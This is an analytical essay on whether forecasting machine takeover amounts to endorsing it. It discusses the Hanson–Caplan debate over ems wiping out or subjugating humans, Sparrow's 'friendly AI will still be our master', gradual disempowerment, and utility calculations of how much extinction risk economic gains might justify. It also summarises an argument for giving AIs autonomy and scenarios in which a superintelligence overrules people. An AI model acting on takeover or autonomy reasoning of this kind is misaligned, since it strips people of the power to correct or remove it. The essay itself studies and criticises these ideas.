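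Caplan overstated his own result in the rejoinder, where he says it implies that humans would probably be "wiped out" within a year. His calculation gives only a 40% chance of losing property, which is not the same as dying, although retirees who lost everything and could not earn wages might well starve. He also does not believe the forecast, because he thinks employers would copy only docile people and the resulting ems would pose no serious threat. He uses the calculation to argue that Hanson's less docile ems would not leave humans in peace for long.

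Hanson never promised safety, but someone who recommends machine rule because people will be comfortable under it needs more than a reasonable hope that they will be. Caplan's point also applies to machines other than ems. A ruling system's treatment of people could change with each new version, so the risk depends on how often the system is replaced as well as on how well the first version treats people.

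### What it means to dominate

The economists Hanson and Caplan debated in New York on 17 October 2016 at an event organised by the Soho Forum (2016). Hanson argued for the resolution that robots "will eventually dominate the world and eliminate human abilities to earn wages", and Caplan argued against it.

Much of the argument was about the word "dominate". In his account of the evening for Econlib (2016), Caplan lists three dictionary senses: having control over something, being its most important part, and being far more powerful or successful than one's competitors. He writes that Hanson used something like the second. When Caplan challenged him, Hanson said that tractors already dominate agriculture and denied that Mark Zuckerberg dominates Facebook.

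In this weak sense, robots could dominate the world without subjugating anyone, as tractors do. Caplan had made a similar point in his review, writing that if humans own most of the em economy, ems dominate them no more than ordinary workers dominate shareholders. Hanson replied that he had chosen his words to acknowledge people who dislike the thought of humans no longer being central. Caplan then called such concerns silly and asked whether anyone should feel bad for the majority shareholders of General Motors because they don't assemble the cars.

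The comparison with shareholders is weaker than Caplan makes it sound. When a company's workers refuse to hand over the profits, the owners can go to a court that the workers don't run. If ems also staffed the courts, the police and the share registry, humans would own the economy only as long as ems kept treating them as its owners. Humans could then hold nearly all the wealth without holding the deciding power. Hanson himself, replying to a commenter on the review, asked how much control stockholders really have over public firms.

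Caplan also reported that Hanson had admitted during their live debate to a 30% chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year of their creation. Hanson commented below the post that he had meant to say "at most" 30%, but was not sure what he had said. Skenazy reports that exactly as many audience members switched to Hanson's side as to Caplan's.

### Whether a kind master is still a master

The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom explains why people might object to being ruled by machines even if the machines never stopped being kind. Pettit belongs to the republican tradition, which is unrelated to the American party. He holds that a person is free only if nobody is in a position to interfere with her choices as they please, and he calls this freedom non-domination. On a more familiar view, she is free as long as nobody actually interferes. Pettit gives the example of a horse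 whose rider lets it wander where it likes. The horse is not free in his sense, because the rider still holds the reins and could steer it whenever he wanted.

Pettit defines domination by what a party is able to do: it dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. Power is "arbitrary" here if nothing forces its holder to follow the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. A master therefore dominates a slave even if he never gives an order, because he could interfere whenever he liked. A tax that citizens can contest in court and vote to repeal interferes with them but need not dominate them.

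Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this theory to superintelligence. He starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that if we are lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Many researchers are trying to work out how to make a superintelligence friendly, but Sparrow argues that success would still leave people unfree. By assumption, a superintelligence could defeat any human attempt to limit its power, so people, like a pet whose owner happens to be nice, would be safe only because it did not want to harm them.

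Sparrow argues that a friendly machine that interfered only for people's good would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one. Asking people what they wanted before acting would not be enough, he says, because people also need to be able to stop a ruler who has not convinced them, and the last check on any government is its citizens' capacity to overthrow it. He doubts that designers could build a machine that would never want to act against people, and he warns that a machine with fixed motives might also have a fixed and mistaken idea of people's interests.

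Sparrow also applies Pettit's test of whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. He expects people living under a superintelligence to fail it. They would try to please the machine, as dogs and cats try to please their owners, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it would respond. He allows that in some circumstances people should agree to become a machine's pets, but says the benefits would have to be spectacular because they would be giving up their freedom.

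Morgan Luck's *Freedom, AI and God* (2024) points out that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would dominate people by Sparrow's standard too, because God could interfere at will and nobody could remove him. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's reasoning should therefore want God not to exist, and Luck expects many people to resist that conclusion.

He then compares two futures in which a rich and decadent humanity decides to destroy or dominate all other intelligent life. In the first, a superintelligence cannot act against human interests, and humanity goes ahead. In the second, the superintelligence can overrule people, and it stops them. The second future is plainly better, even though the superintelligence dominates people in it. Luck concludes that we should want the best amount of freedom, which need not be the largest. He supports this with the example of parenthood, where removing all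 of parents' power over their children would deprive the children of care and intimacy.

Luck's example shows that domination can be worth having when it prevents something terrible. It is less useful for defending the economic bargain, in which people give up their freedom for higher incomes rather than to protect anyone else. Luck accepts that the comparison with parents is limited because adults are not vulnerable in the way children are. Children also grow up, and courts can remove them from abusive parents. Luck says he is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

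### If only welfare counts

On a welfare view, what matters is how well people's lives go for them, including how healthy and happy they are and how many of their wishes come true. Power matters only through its effects on these things. Luck quotes the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as saying that we want to be the family pet and have someone take care of us all the time. If a machine ruler did this, a defender of the welfare view would see nothing to regret.

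The view has some force in the one-in-ten case. A survivor whose income rises from $10,000 to $100,000 may be able to leave a violent husband, refuse a dangerous job or pay for her child's operation. She may have had very little say in how her country was governed before the machines came. Calling her unfree now, when she has more choices than ever, seems to reflect the concerns of people who were already comfortable more than her own.

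But her welfare depends on what the machines do next, and she cannot correct them if they misjudge what is good for her or if a new version no longer cares. The small chance of either adds up over the years, as in Caplan's calculation. So the welfare view also gives people a strong reason to want checks on their rulers. The two views disagree completely only when the ruler is certain to stay kind and judge correctly. Sparrow would say that people are unfree even then, whereas a defender of the welfare view would say that they have lost nothing. That case should not count for much, because nobody can offer people that certainty.

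Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, thinks humans will very probably not remain dominant by any measure, and that this need not be a disaster. He predicts that artificial minds, along with humans who upgrade their own thinking, will gradually gain most of the world's wealth and political influence. He expects ordinary humans to become economically obsolete, but peacefully and with enough time to prepare a comfortable retirement or to join the machines by copying their minds into computers. People would still trade with machines, relying on property and government benefits instead of their labour.

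A declining share of power is not in itself an injury. Parents lose influence as their children grow up, and few of them want to stop it. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* argues that if we let children grow up and become powerful, we have no reason to refuse the same to AIs with the right kind of mind. Whether machines have such minds is a separate question, and for the people who lose power, keeping enough of it to protect themselves matters at least as much. Barnett does not expect humans to control the legal system forever. Once they lose control, his retirees would depend on laws that others could change, including those that grant their benefits.

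### Losing power when nobody seizes it

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that, like Barnett's forecast, involves no takeover. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need humans to take part. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As machines replace people in these roles, the institutions have less reason to serve human interests. Each replacement can be sensible for whoever makes it, because a firm that keeps human managers may lose business to one that doesn't.

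Losses in one area can then speed up losses in another. A firm run by machines can spend its profits on lobbying for rules that suit it, and a government that raises its revenue from such firms has less to fear from voters who pay no tax. The paper concludes that people could permanently lose their influence over the future even if no machine ever rebelled and no single step looked like a defeat. Butler's treatise has much the same idea, predicting that human bondage will arrive "noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches".

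Barnett and Kulveit's group largely agree on the direction of events, but disagree about whether institutions will go on protecting people they no longer need. Democracies already pay pensions to millions of people who do not work, which supports Barnett's view, but pensioners vote, and workers expect to draw pensions themselves. States that rely on oil revenue are perhaps the closest existing comparison, since they depend less on their citizens' taxes, and the evidence from them is mixed. Norway is a democracy, while several Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits but little political power. All of these states still need human officials and soldiers, so the comparison probably understates the risk that people would lose protection.

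Some influence of this kind may already exist on a small scale. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies the republican idea of freedom to advertising and social media algorithms, which can affect people's thoughts and behaviour without their noticing. People also have limited power over these algorithms. Few would call a person subjugated because an algorithm chooses her advertisements, so judging machine rule requires a way to decide when reliance on machines becomes subjugation.

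### Telling subjugation from dependence

In his 1863 letter, Butler urges people to destroy every machine and says that if this is impossible, humanity is already enslaved. As a test of subjugation, this is too strict. People could not give up farming without mass starvation, but that doesn't mean they are enslaved to wheat. Dependence becomes subjugation only when something else makes the decisions and people cannot overrule it. Three more specific questions help to distinguish dependence from subjugation.

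1. Can people refuse a particular decision without losing their food, home or income?
2. Can they leave, and live somewhere that the machines do not control?
3. Can they reverse the arrangement, at a cost they would survive?

The answer "yes, as long as the machines allow it" counts as no, because a slave with a kind master could say the same.

| Arrangement | Refuse? | Leave? | Reverse? | Result |
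|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's electricity grid | With difficulty | With difficulty | Yes, by changing its rules or operators | Dependence |
| Hanson's retirees, with human courts and police | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the courts can enforce rulings against ems | Dependence |
| Hanson's retirees, with em courts and police | Only if ems allow it | Only if ems allow it | No | Subjugation |
| Rule by a kind superintelligence | Only if it allows it | Only if it allows it | No | Subjugation |
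| Gradual disempowerment | Less and less | Less and less | At first, at a rising cost | Dependence that becomes subjugation |

Reversal is the most important of the three, because people who can reverse an arrangement can also win back the power to refuse and to leave. It is also the hardest to judge in advance. In Butler's *Erewhon*, "The Book of the Machines" warns that suddenly withdrawing steam power would bring anarchy, because the population has grown by relying on it. The Erewhonians destroyed their machines anyway, but the longer they waited, the more harm this would have done. A government that wanted to keep reversal possible would therefore have to preserve human skills and working alternatives while doing so still seemed wasteful.

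Many people already fail all three tests under human rulers. Someone who lives in a closed dictatorship cannot safely refuse an order, cross the border or vote the government out, and machine rule might make her richer without making her less free. But a machine ruler would not have to grow old and die, as human dictators do, and it might not need humans to carry out its orders, so there might be no soldiers who could refuse to shoot.

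## Arguing that it could happen without endorsing it

Believing that something could happen is logically independent of accepting it. Someone can believe that machines could kill a tenth of humanity and spend her career trying to prevent it. Hanson expects ems to do nearly all the world's work, and Barnett expects artificial minds to gain most of its wealth, but these predictions alone don't show that either man would welcome what he predicts.

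A speaker who means only to describe a future of partial extinction or subjugation by machines can still end up recommending it, and a disclaimer doesn't show whether she has. One test is whether her claim, if true, would give a listener a reason to prefer one future to another, as a ranking of futures would and a forecast alone would not.

### When a forecaster rates the future

In an Econlib post on 13 June 2016, Caplan asked Hanson to rate three things on a scale from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise): the Earth as it is, the age of em as Hanson describes it, and the age of em if it ends in human extinction within a year. Before giving his ratings, Hanson stressed that his book presents him as an expert on facts, not values, so his personal values should have no bearing on its quality.

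| Future | Hanson's rating |
|---|---|
| Humans continue without any AI until they naturally die out | 2 |
| Humanity reaches the em stage, with a decent chance of continuing further | 5 |
| Humanity reaches the em stage, and biological humans die out a year later | 4.9 |

Caplan's first row was the present-day Earth. Hanson took the question about extinction to concern the value of the entire future, so he substituted a future in which AI never appears. He therefore gave his 2 to that future, not to life today.

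The next day, again on Econlib, Caplan accused Hanson of treating imminent human extinction as "a minor cost of progress". Hanson replied in the comments that a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 is a "HUGE harm" if the total value of the future is huge, which he thinks it is.

Each of them has a point. Hanson didn't say how many lives a rating point represents, but if the full ten points represent the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's 2013 illustration, a tenth of a point is 10¹⁴ lives. That is about 12,000 times the present population, which is far too many to call minor. But choices depend on the differences between ratings. Moving from a future without AI to the em stage gains 3 points, and human extinction cancels only a thirtieth of that gain, so Caplan's phrase fairly describes the proportion.

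The ratings also make the risk to humans irrelevant to the choice. If p is the probability that biological humans die out within the year, the expected rating of the em future is:

5 − 0.1p

This never falls below 4.9, even if p is 1. So on Hanson's numbers, doing without AI would not be better even if human extinction were certain.

Hanson's disclaimer therefore holds for his book but not for his ratings. His forecasts of wages and city sizes would be just as accurate if he hated the em world. The ratings, however, are value judgements that commit him to the view that a future in which humans soon die out is better than one without AI. Most of the 4.9 presumably comes from the value of ems' lives, so it also depends on whether ems matter morally. The ratings don't quite commit him to acceptance, because he could think one future better than another and still hold that nobody may bring it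 about by exposing people to death without their agreement. He didn't address this in the exchange, so his position on acceptance is unclear.

Caplan also thought that Hanson's values explained why Hanson had written so little about biological humans. In his rejoinder on *The Age of Em*, Caplan points out that biological humans become fabulously rich almost overnight in Hanson's scenario, and asks how happy they would be, how many children they would have and what would happen to religion. Hanson said he had written little about them because very little happens to them during the em era. Caplan found this bizarre, which is somewhat fair, but the omission is better evidence of what interests Hanson than of what he would approve of.

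In *My Questions For Bryan*, a blog post from the same week, Hanson suggested a way to keep values out of the argument. He asked critics to accept the scenario's premises, whatever they thought of its likelihood or value, and to compare the scope and accuracy of his forecasts with what tenured professors of social science would achieve at the same task. Caplan put him at the 20th percentile for accuracy. Caplan thinks people would copy the most robot-like workers and treat the copies as slaves, which would make at least 90% of the book's details wrong. Hanson answered that many of the details, such as the effect of traffic congestion on the size of cities, hardly depend on the ems' personalities. Neither man's values could settle this disagreement, and an expert on facts should prefer to argue about questions of that kind.

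### Arguing from premises one rejects

Caplan added up small risks over many generations of ems and argued that ems would probably wipe out humanity within a year. But he also wrote that he was "not even slightly worried about robots wiping out mankind", and that it would be the worst thing ever to happen.

These statements are consistent because Caplan's argument is conditional. He argues that if ems arrive and live as Hanson describes, the result would probably be the end of humanity. This does not commit him to predicting either event. He doubts that such ems will arrive, since he puts the chance of ems emerging within a century at about 1% and expects any that did emerge to be docile.

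Much of the writing on AI takeover is also conditional. Greenblatt's estimate of the death toll assumes that a takeover has happened, and repeating it without that condition attributes to him a far gloomier forecast than he made. Leaving out the "if" in Caplan's case would make him seem to predict extinction, although he thinks the danger is negligible.

A conditional argument does not show that the danger is negligible, though. If Caplan's 1% is right and ems turn out as Hanson describes, Caplan's figure of 40% for the first year gives a 0.4% chance of disaster. Caplan counted that disaster as the death of everyone, which would mean about 33 million expected deaths at today's population. He would put the chance much lower, because he thinks Hanson is wrong about what ems would be like. But his lack of worry then depends on how confident he is that Hanson is wrong, and the conditional argument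 does not support that confidence.

The defence also fails if the speaker endorses the conclusion elsewhere. Caplan accused Hanson of a "motte-and-bailey". According to Caplan, Hanson routinely presents the age of em favourably, says when challenged that he is only describing it, and resumes his advocacy a few days later.

Caplan's example is a passage about wages near subsistence level, which Hanson concedes readers may find a "strange and perhaps scary prospect". So, Hanson continues, it is worth remembering that almost all humans lived on such wages until a few hundred years ago, and that a billion still do. He told Caplan that calling a fact worth remembering is different from telling people not to worry. That is true, but by writing "so", Hanson presents the fact as a response to the reader's fear. Caplan's reading is the natural one here, although one reassuring passage is weak evidence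 that the whole book is advocacy.

### "Acceptable" as a table heading

Two tables in Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence show the highest risk of death at which launching superintelligence would still increase the life expectancy of people now alive. Bostrom heads both tables "Acceptable AI-risk". In the text above them he is more careful, writing that under his first set of assumptions a launch increases remaining life expectancy if the chance of annihilation is below 97%. Calling that risk "acceptable" goes further than estimating its effect on life expectancy, because it implies that taking the risk is permissible.

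His wording varies elsewhere too. In the conclusion, he describes very high risks as potentially "worth incurring in terms of quality-adjusted life expectancy", which includes the measure he is using. In the abstract, he writes that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", but the moral standpoint this depends on is in the previous sentence.

When a reader objected online that the model makes a 97% risk acceptable, Bostrom replied that it isn't meant to show this and that saying so could be highly misleading. The model shows only that launching raises life expectancy up to that level of risk, under the given assumptions, and it leaves out other important things, such as how the gains and losses are distributed. His reply clearly separates the calculation from the moral judgement, but it contradicts the heading of his own tables, which he should have changed.

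Other readers expected Bostrom's disclaimers to have little effect. One predicted that people would cite the paper "in informal motte-and-bailey way", using a technically correct calculation to support a vague sense that faster is better. Another complained that he rarely wrote in the form "if you had belief X, then Y would make sense", and that almost no reader would see how much the result depended on his choice of moral view.

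The end of the paper supports their worry. Right after writing that the analysis does not on its own support any policy, Bostrom offers a possible practical conclusion, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) and be prepared to slow down before deploying it fully. Although tentative, this is still advice, and readers will remember the slogan more easily than the disclaimer before it.

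Bostrom told his critics that he would not, all things considered, endorse the person-affecting stance. He defended exploring its implications because it might be one part of a more plausible view, and because philosophers routinely work out what follows from positions they don't fully hold. His earlier papers had done the same for the impersonal view. When a critic said he should have stated his central assumption up front, he pointed to his subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*.

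The critic answered that existing people also care about the future of humanity. If a woman alive today would give up ten years of her life so that humanity could continue after her, a count of her expected years omits that preference. So the subtitle does not tell readers how narrow the measure is. Bostrom is still right that calculating what a view implies is not the same as endorsing it.

The choice of words matters particularly for subjugation, because someone who saw only the word "tolerable" would not learn how the calculation treats it. Bostrom notes that the "highest tolerable probability" of misaligned superintelligence, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, could plausibly be as high as 100% on his assumptions, because it is far from certain that such a system would kill everyone. If people lived for centuries under a ruler they could not remove, a calculation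 based on life expectancy would count that as a great success, unless it gave their lives a lower quality.

### Kahn and the survivable war

The same dispute arose over nuclear weapons more than sixty years earlier. Herman Kahn, an analyst at RAND, disagreed with the common belief that an all-out nuclear war would annihilate both sides. Kahn (1959), in *How Many Can Be Saved*, argued that such a war would be an unprecedented but limited catastrophe. He developed the argument in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*, reports that the book sold 30,000 copies and that Kahn dedicated it "to the goal of anticipating, alleviating and avoiding crises".

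Kahn thought that possible nuclear wars differed enormously and that policy should aim for the less terrible ones. A war that killed a third of the United States' population and erased two generations of economic growth would be dreadful, but a worse war was possible. In *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence*, Kahn (1960) considered not only deaths but also genetic damage, postwar medical problems and the time a country would need to recover. Comparing a machine takeover that kills a tenth of humanity with one that kills nine tenths is the same kind of exercise.

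Many readers found Kahn's book repellent. A writer in The New York Review of Books recalled five years later that most had thought it coldblooded. The harshest attack came from James R. Newman, a mathematician and an editor of Scientific American. *The Great Deterrent Dialogue*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, recounts that he charged Kahn with "bloodthirsty irrationality" and called the book "a moral tract on mass murder".

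Kahn's *In Defense of Thinking* (1962) answered three objections: that nobody should think about nuclear war in detail, that only the military or the government should do so, and that the public should not see the results. Kahn compared his critics to kings who punished messengers for bad news. He answered the charge that only callous people could do such work by pointing out that nobody shows a surgeon pictures of the patient's children during an operation. He added that books on surgery do not caption a picture "A particularly deplorable tumor", and that experts on war cannot repeat "If, heaven forbid" before every sentence. He argued that the public needed the analysis because in a democracy it would directly or indirectly decide the policy.

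This is a good defence of a neutral tone, but a surgery book with a neutral tone would not call the tumor in a picture "acceptable". Analysts who leave out expressions of horror should also leave out expressions of approval.

The surgeon comparison is also weaker because describing a tumour does not make it grow, whereas leaders who come to believe that a nuclear war is survivable may take greater risks of starting one. Kahn feared the opposite effect, that people who assumed the worst was inevitable would give up and stop preparing. Either effect is possible, and the same is true of forecasts that machines would leave survivors. It is reasonable to ask forecasters to consider how people will use their forecasts. Failing to do so is careless, but it is a different fault from condoning the deaths.

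Kahn went beyond description. He argued that unless Americans were willing to abdicate their responsibilities, they were committed to maintaining terrifying weapons, with all the incalculable risks, until someone found a better arrangement. He knowingly accepted keeping weapons that might kill hundreds of millions of people because the alternatives seemed worse. But he said so openly and gave his reasons, so a critic could dispute those reasons without accusing him of enjoying the subject.

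Some critics did engage with the argument. Peierls (1961), in *Agonising Misappraisal*, opened his review by granting that refusing to think about unpleasant facts is a common human weakness. Shuttleworth, in *Closed System*, accepted that enough civil defence could prevent total devastation, but added that a nuclear war would also have very few casualties if everyone had first moved to the moon. Shuttleworth's joke shows that Kahn's conclusion depends on how much protection a country could really provide, which Newman's insults do not address.

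### Why readers take explanation for approval

Newman's reaction was not unusual. In three exploratory studies published in 1999, social psychologists tested whether explaining a harmful act makes people more lenient towards whoever committed it. Participants who first wrote explanations of the act were more condoning than those who simply formed an impression of the perpetrator. Participants who read social-psychological explanations of harmful acts judged the researcher to be more condoning. The psychologists had expected explanations that emphasise a person's situation over his character to have this effect.

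Later experiments on business misconduct suggest the same thing. In *Account-giving for a corporate transgression influences moral judgment*, researchers had 324 students either explain a corporation's use of child labour or only read about it. Those who explained it condemned it less. In a second experiment, with 101 students, those who wrote justifications for the company's conduct condoned it more than those who wrote denials on its behalf.

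These results make it more understandable that people suspect forecasters of approving of what they predict. An economist who says that competition would force firms to hand power to machines is explaining harm by the situation, which is the kind of explanation the psychologists expected to seem lenient. Forecasters should be wary too, since working out why something terrible would happen may make it seem less terrible to them. But the experiments compare average attitudes between groups, so they cannot show that a particular forecaster approves of the harm. They also concern harm that someone has already done, and attitudes toward predicted harm may differ.

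People treat some values, such as life or justice, as sacred, and regard it as shameful even to compare them with money. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls such a comparison a taboo trade-off, and calls a choice between two sacred values, such as one life or another, a tragic trade-off. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) predicted that people would condemn someone for contemplating a taboo trade-off, even if he then rejected it.

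In their first experiment, the researchers recruited 127 students from campus political groups, ranging from libertarians to Marxists. The students judged five ordinary purchases, such as food and legal defence, and nine that the researchers expected most people to find offensive, such as votes, body organs and the right to adopt an orphan. On a seven-point scale, average outrage was 2.68 for the ordinary purchases and 4.48 for the others. The libertarians hardly objected, though there were only twelve of them. Mainstream liberals and conservatives were more willing to volunteer for a campaign against selling adoption rights if they had first thought about the offensive purchases. The researchers call this "moral cleansing", meaning an effort to reaffirm one's values after thinking about a violation of them.

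The second experiment comes closer to the dispute over machines. Each of 228 participants read one of eight versions of a story about Robert, a hospital manager. In the taboo versions, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or use the money for other hospital needs, such as equipment and salaries. In the tragic versions, he had one liver and had to choose which of two dying children would receive it. The versions also differed in what he chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought. Participants' average outrage, on a scale from 1 to 7, was as follows.

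| Robert's decision | Quick and easy | Slow and difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Saves Johnny instead of keeping the money | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Keeps the money for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Gives the only liver to Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Gives the only liver to the other child | 4.31 | 3.33 |

People were almost two points more outraged at Robert when he thought for a long time before saving Johnny at the hospital's expense, even though the boy lived either way. When he had to choose between two children, thinking for a long time made people view him more favourably. An analyst who spends thirty pages calculating how many deaths a tenfold rise in incomes would justify should therefore expect some hostility for doing the calculation, even if the answer is none.

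The participants' reaction makes some sense, because if Robert struggles to decide whether a boy's life is worth more than new equipment, that is some evidence about his priorities. But a long calculation is different from that struggle, since the analyst may be doing it because someone else has proposed the bargain and nobody has checked the figures. Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge a man who had to make the decision, so their result supports only a cautious guess about how people judge someone who analyses it.

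Outrage also depends on how a speaker describes the trade. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. The one-in-ten case exchanges lives for incomes, which is highly taboo. Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery sets lives against lives and makes the choice look tragic. That description can be accurate, since a technology that cured fatal diseases would save lives. But if the gain is only money, the surgery comparison makes the trade easier to accept even though it is no better.

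### Stating the claim and reading it fairly

A speaker who wants to discuss the one-in-ten case without endorsing it can do so in five steps.

1. Name the claim. The speaker says whether she thinks the outcome possible, likely, better on some measure or acceptable.
2. Name the measure, such as total income or expected years of life, and keep it in the same sentence as the result.
3. List what the measure omits. Total income omits the loss of life itself, who rules afterwards and whether the victims agreed to the risk.
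4. Keep evaluative words out of tables and headings, because people copy these without the surrounding text.
5. Say what she would do if the choice were hers.

She might then write: "If machines killed 820 million people at random and everyone else's income rose tenfold, total income would be nine times what it is now. This counts each death only as a lost income. I don't expect machines to do this, and I would vote to stop any project I thought would cause it." Three sentences are enough to make the argument in a way that nobody could fairly call an endorsement.

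Following the fourth step usually means replacing a verdict with the quantity behind it.

| Evaluative wording | Neutral wording |
|---|---|
| Acceptable AI risk | Risk below which a launch raises life expectancy |
| Minor cost of progress | Loss of 0.1 points, against a gain of 3 |
| Survivable war | War after which the country continues, with the number of deaths and the years of recovery |

The fifth step is the most demanding for the speaker. Declaring good intentions once is enough, and Kahn would rightly object to a rule that experts must keep doing so. Some speakers will have good reasons to decline, such as being undecided. Someone who has ranked a future with mass death above the alternative has less excuse for declining, because listeners will reasonably wonder whether she would act on that ranking.

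Critics, in turn, should not infer approval from a forecast. A calm tone, a long calculation or an interest in horrible subjects is not enough to show approval. A ranking, a recommendation or a word like "acceptable" is evidence of it, but a critic should attribute to the speaker only what that evidence supports. Hanson's ratings show that he thinks one future is better than another, but not that he would impose it on anyone. Critics should also include the condition when they quote a conditional claim, and the measure when they quote a calculated result. A critic who still suspects approval should ask the speaker, as Caplan did.

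## Calculating how much risk of death a gain would justify

Anyone who would accept the one-in-ten case for her own sake is claiming that ten times her income is worth a 10% chance of death. Economists can check this claim roughly by looking at how people trade money against small risks of death, for example when they take a dangerous job for higher pay. These choices suggest how much people value a year of life compared with their income, and economists can use that to estimate the largest risk that a given gain would justify. For AI, published estimates of this limit range from about 2% to 97%. They differ mostly because researchers make different assumptions about how quickly extra income loses value and whether AI will lengthen lives.

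### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is what a group of people would together give up to prevent one expected death among them. Suppose 10,000 workers each face an extra one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, and each would give up $1,000 in wages to avoid it. Together they would give up $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life in this group is $10 million. This figure describes only how they trade money against small risks, and doesn't mean that any of them has agreed to die for $10 million.

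In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) takes about $10 million as a typical value for the life of a 40-year-old American who might live another 40 years, or $250,000 for each year. Consumption per person in the United States is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth 6.25 times what a person consumes in it, which Jones rounds to 6.

This factor corrects the mistake of treating death as no worse than having no money. If a year's present consumption counts as 1 unit, a year of life is worth 6. If each extra dollar were worth as much as the last, a tenfold income would add 9 units and make each year worth 15. A person should then accept any risk of death below 1 − 6/15, or 60%. This limit is lower than the 90% obtained by counting only income, but it is still far too high, because most people value the tenth $10,000 much less than the first.

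### The one-in-ten case as a single choice

Economists describe this decline with a number called curvature, written γ. The higher it is, the faster extra income loses value. Jones uses a standard family of formulas, in which u is the value of a year lived at consumption c:

u(c) = ū + log c, if γ = 1

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), if γ is above 1

Death has a value of 0, present consumption is set to 1, and log is the natural logarithm. The constant ū is set so that a year at present consumption is worth 6. With a curvature of 1, known as log utility, every doubling of income adds the same amount, so value rises without limit. With a higher curvature, each doubling adds less than the one before, and no income can raise the value of a year above ū.

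Suppose that a person can keep her present income or accept a risk x of immediate death in return for ten times as much. Accepting is better if (1 − x) × u(10) is greater than u(1), which means:

x < 1 − u(1)/u(10)

At curvature 2, ū is 7, so a year is worth 7 − 1 = 6 now and 7 − 1/10 = 6.9 with ten times the income. The limit is 1 − 6/6.9, or 13.0%. Jones wrote his formulas for extinction, but they also apply to the one-in-ten case because he treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the death of 10% of people.

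| Curvature | Value of a year now | Value on a tenfold income | Highest justified risk if incomes would otherwise stand still | Highest justified risk if incomes would grow 2% a year anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 6 | 8.30 | 27.7% | 24.8% |
| 2 | 6 | 6.9 | 13.0% | 6.5% |
| 3 | 6 | 6.495 | 7.6% | 2.5% |

If incomes would otherwise stand still, a 10% risk of death is worth taking at curvature 1 or 2 but not at curvature 3, with the cutoff at about 2.45. Making the survivors even richer would justify little extra risk at curvature 2 or 3, because even an infinite income would justify a risk of only 14.3% at curvature 2 and 7.7% at curvature 3.

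The last column of the table assumes that incomes would grow by 2% a year without the bargain, rather than stand still. People would then become ten times richer in about 115 years without machines killing anyone, so the bargain only makes them that rich sooner. With the bargain, incomes jump tenfold at once and then grow at the same 2%. Following Jones, each year counts about 2% less than the one before, half of it because people discount the future and half because they may die first. On these assumptions, a 10% risk is too high at curvature 2 as well, and only log utility still favours the bargain.

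The result also depends on assuming that a year of life is worth six times yearly consumption. With incomes otherwise standing still, a 10% risk is worth taking at curvature 2 only if that multiple is below 8.1. At curvature 3 it would have to be below about 4.5, and under log utility it could be as high as 20.7. These calculations extrapolate from choices about tiny risks, such as one in 10,000, to a risk a thousand times larger. The formulas account for money mattering less to people as they get richer, but no one has observed large numbers of people taking a one-in-ten chance of death for a higher income.

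The factor of six is also based on American figures, and the person in the one-in-ten case who now lives on $10,000 has a quarter of average American consumption. Jones points out that poorer people should be more willing to gamble, because extra money does more for them. But applying his American figures directly to someone on $10,000 gives strange results. At curvature 2, she should accept a 55% risk of death for a tenfold income. At curvature 3, her life is rated worse than death, although billions of people live on less and want to go on living. It is more sensible to assume that each person values a year at about six times her own consumption. The limits in the table then apply to both rich and poor people.

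The table also assumes that survivors' lives change only in how much they can consume. The limits would fall if machines ruled the survivors and this made each year of their lives slightly worse. At curvature 2, with incomes otherwise standing still, a 10% risk would be too high if subjugation reduced the value of a survivor's year by only 3.4%. Under log utility, the reduction would have to be about 20%.

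### How long to run a dangerous machine

Jones's first model is about when to stop running an advanced AI. Each year of running it raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He assumes optimistic growth, and says he made up the risk figure to illustrate the trade-off. After T years, consumption is e^(0.10T) times its starting level, and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−0.01T).

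Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Running the AI for one more year gives up 1% of v in expectation and gains 10% of consumption. It is therefore worth continuing as long as:

0.01 × v < 0.10, or v < 10

v starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. The best time to stop is when v reaches 10.

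Under log utility, v equals 6 + log c, so log c has to reach 4, which happens when consumption is e⁴, or about 55, times its starting level. At 10% growth this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. This is the source of the well-known result that log utility justifies a one-in-three chance of extinction for a more than fifty-fold rise in income. One in three is the risk at the best stopping point, but log utility can justify more. Someone offered the whole 55-fold rise at once, with no chance to stop earlier, should accept a risk of up to 1 − 6/10, or 40%.

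A year at 55 times present consumption is worth 10 units, and humanity has a 67% chance of surviving to enjoy it, so the gamble's expected value is 6.7. Never starting the AI gives 6. Accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction therefore raises expected value by only about 12%.

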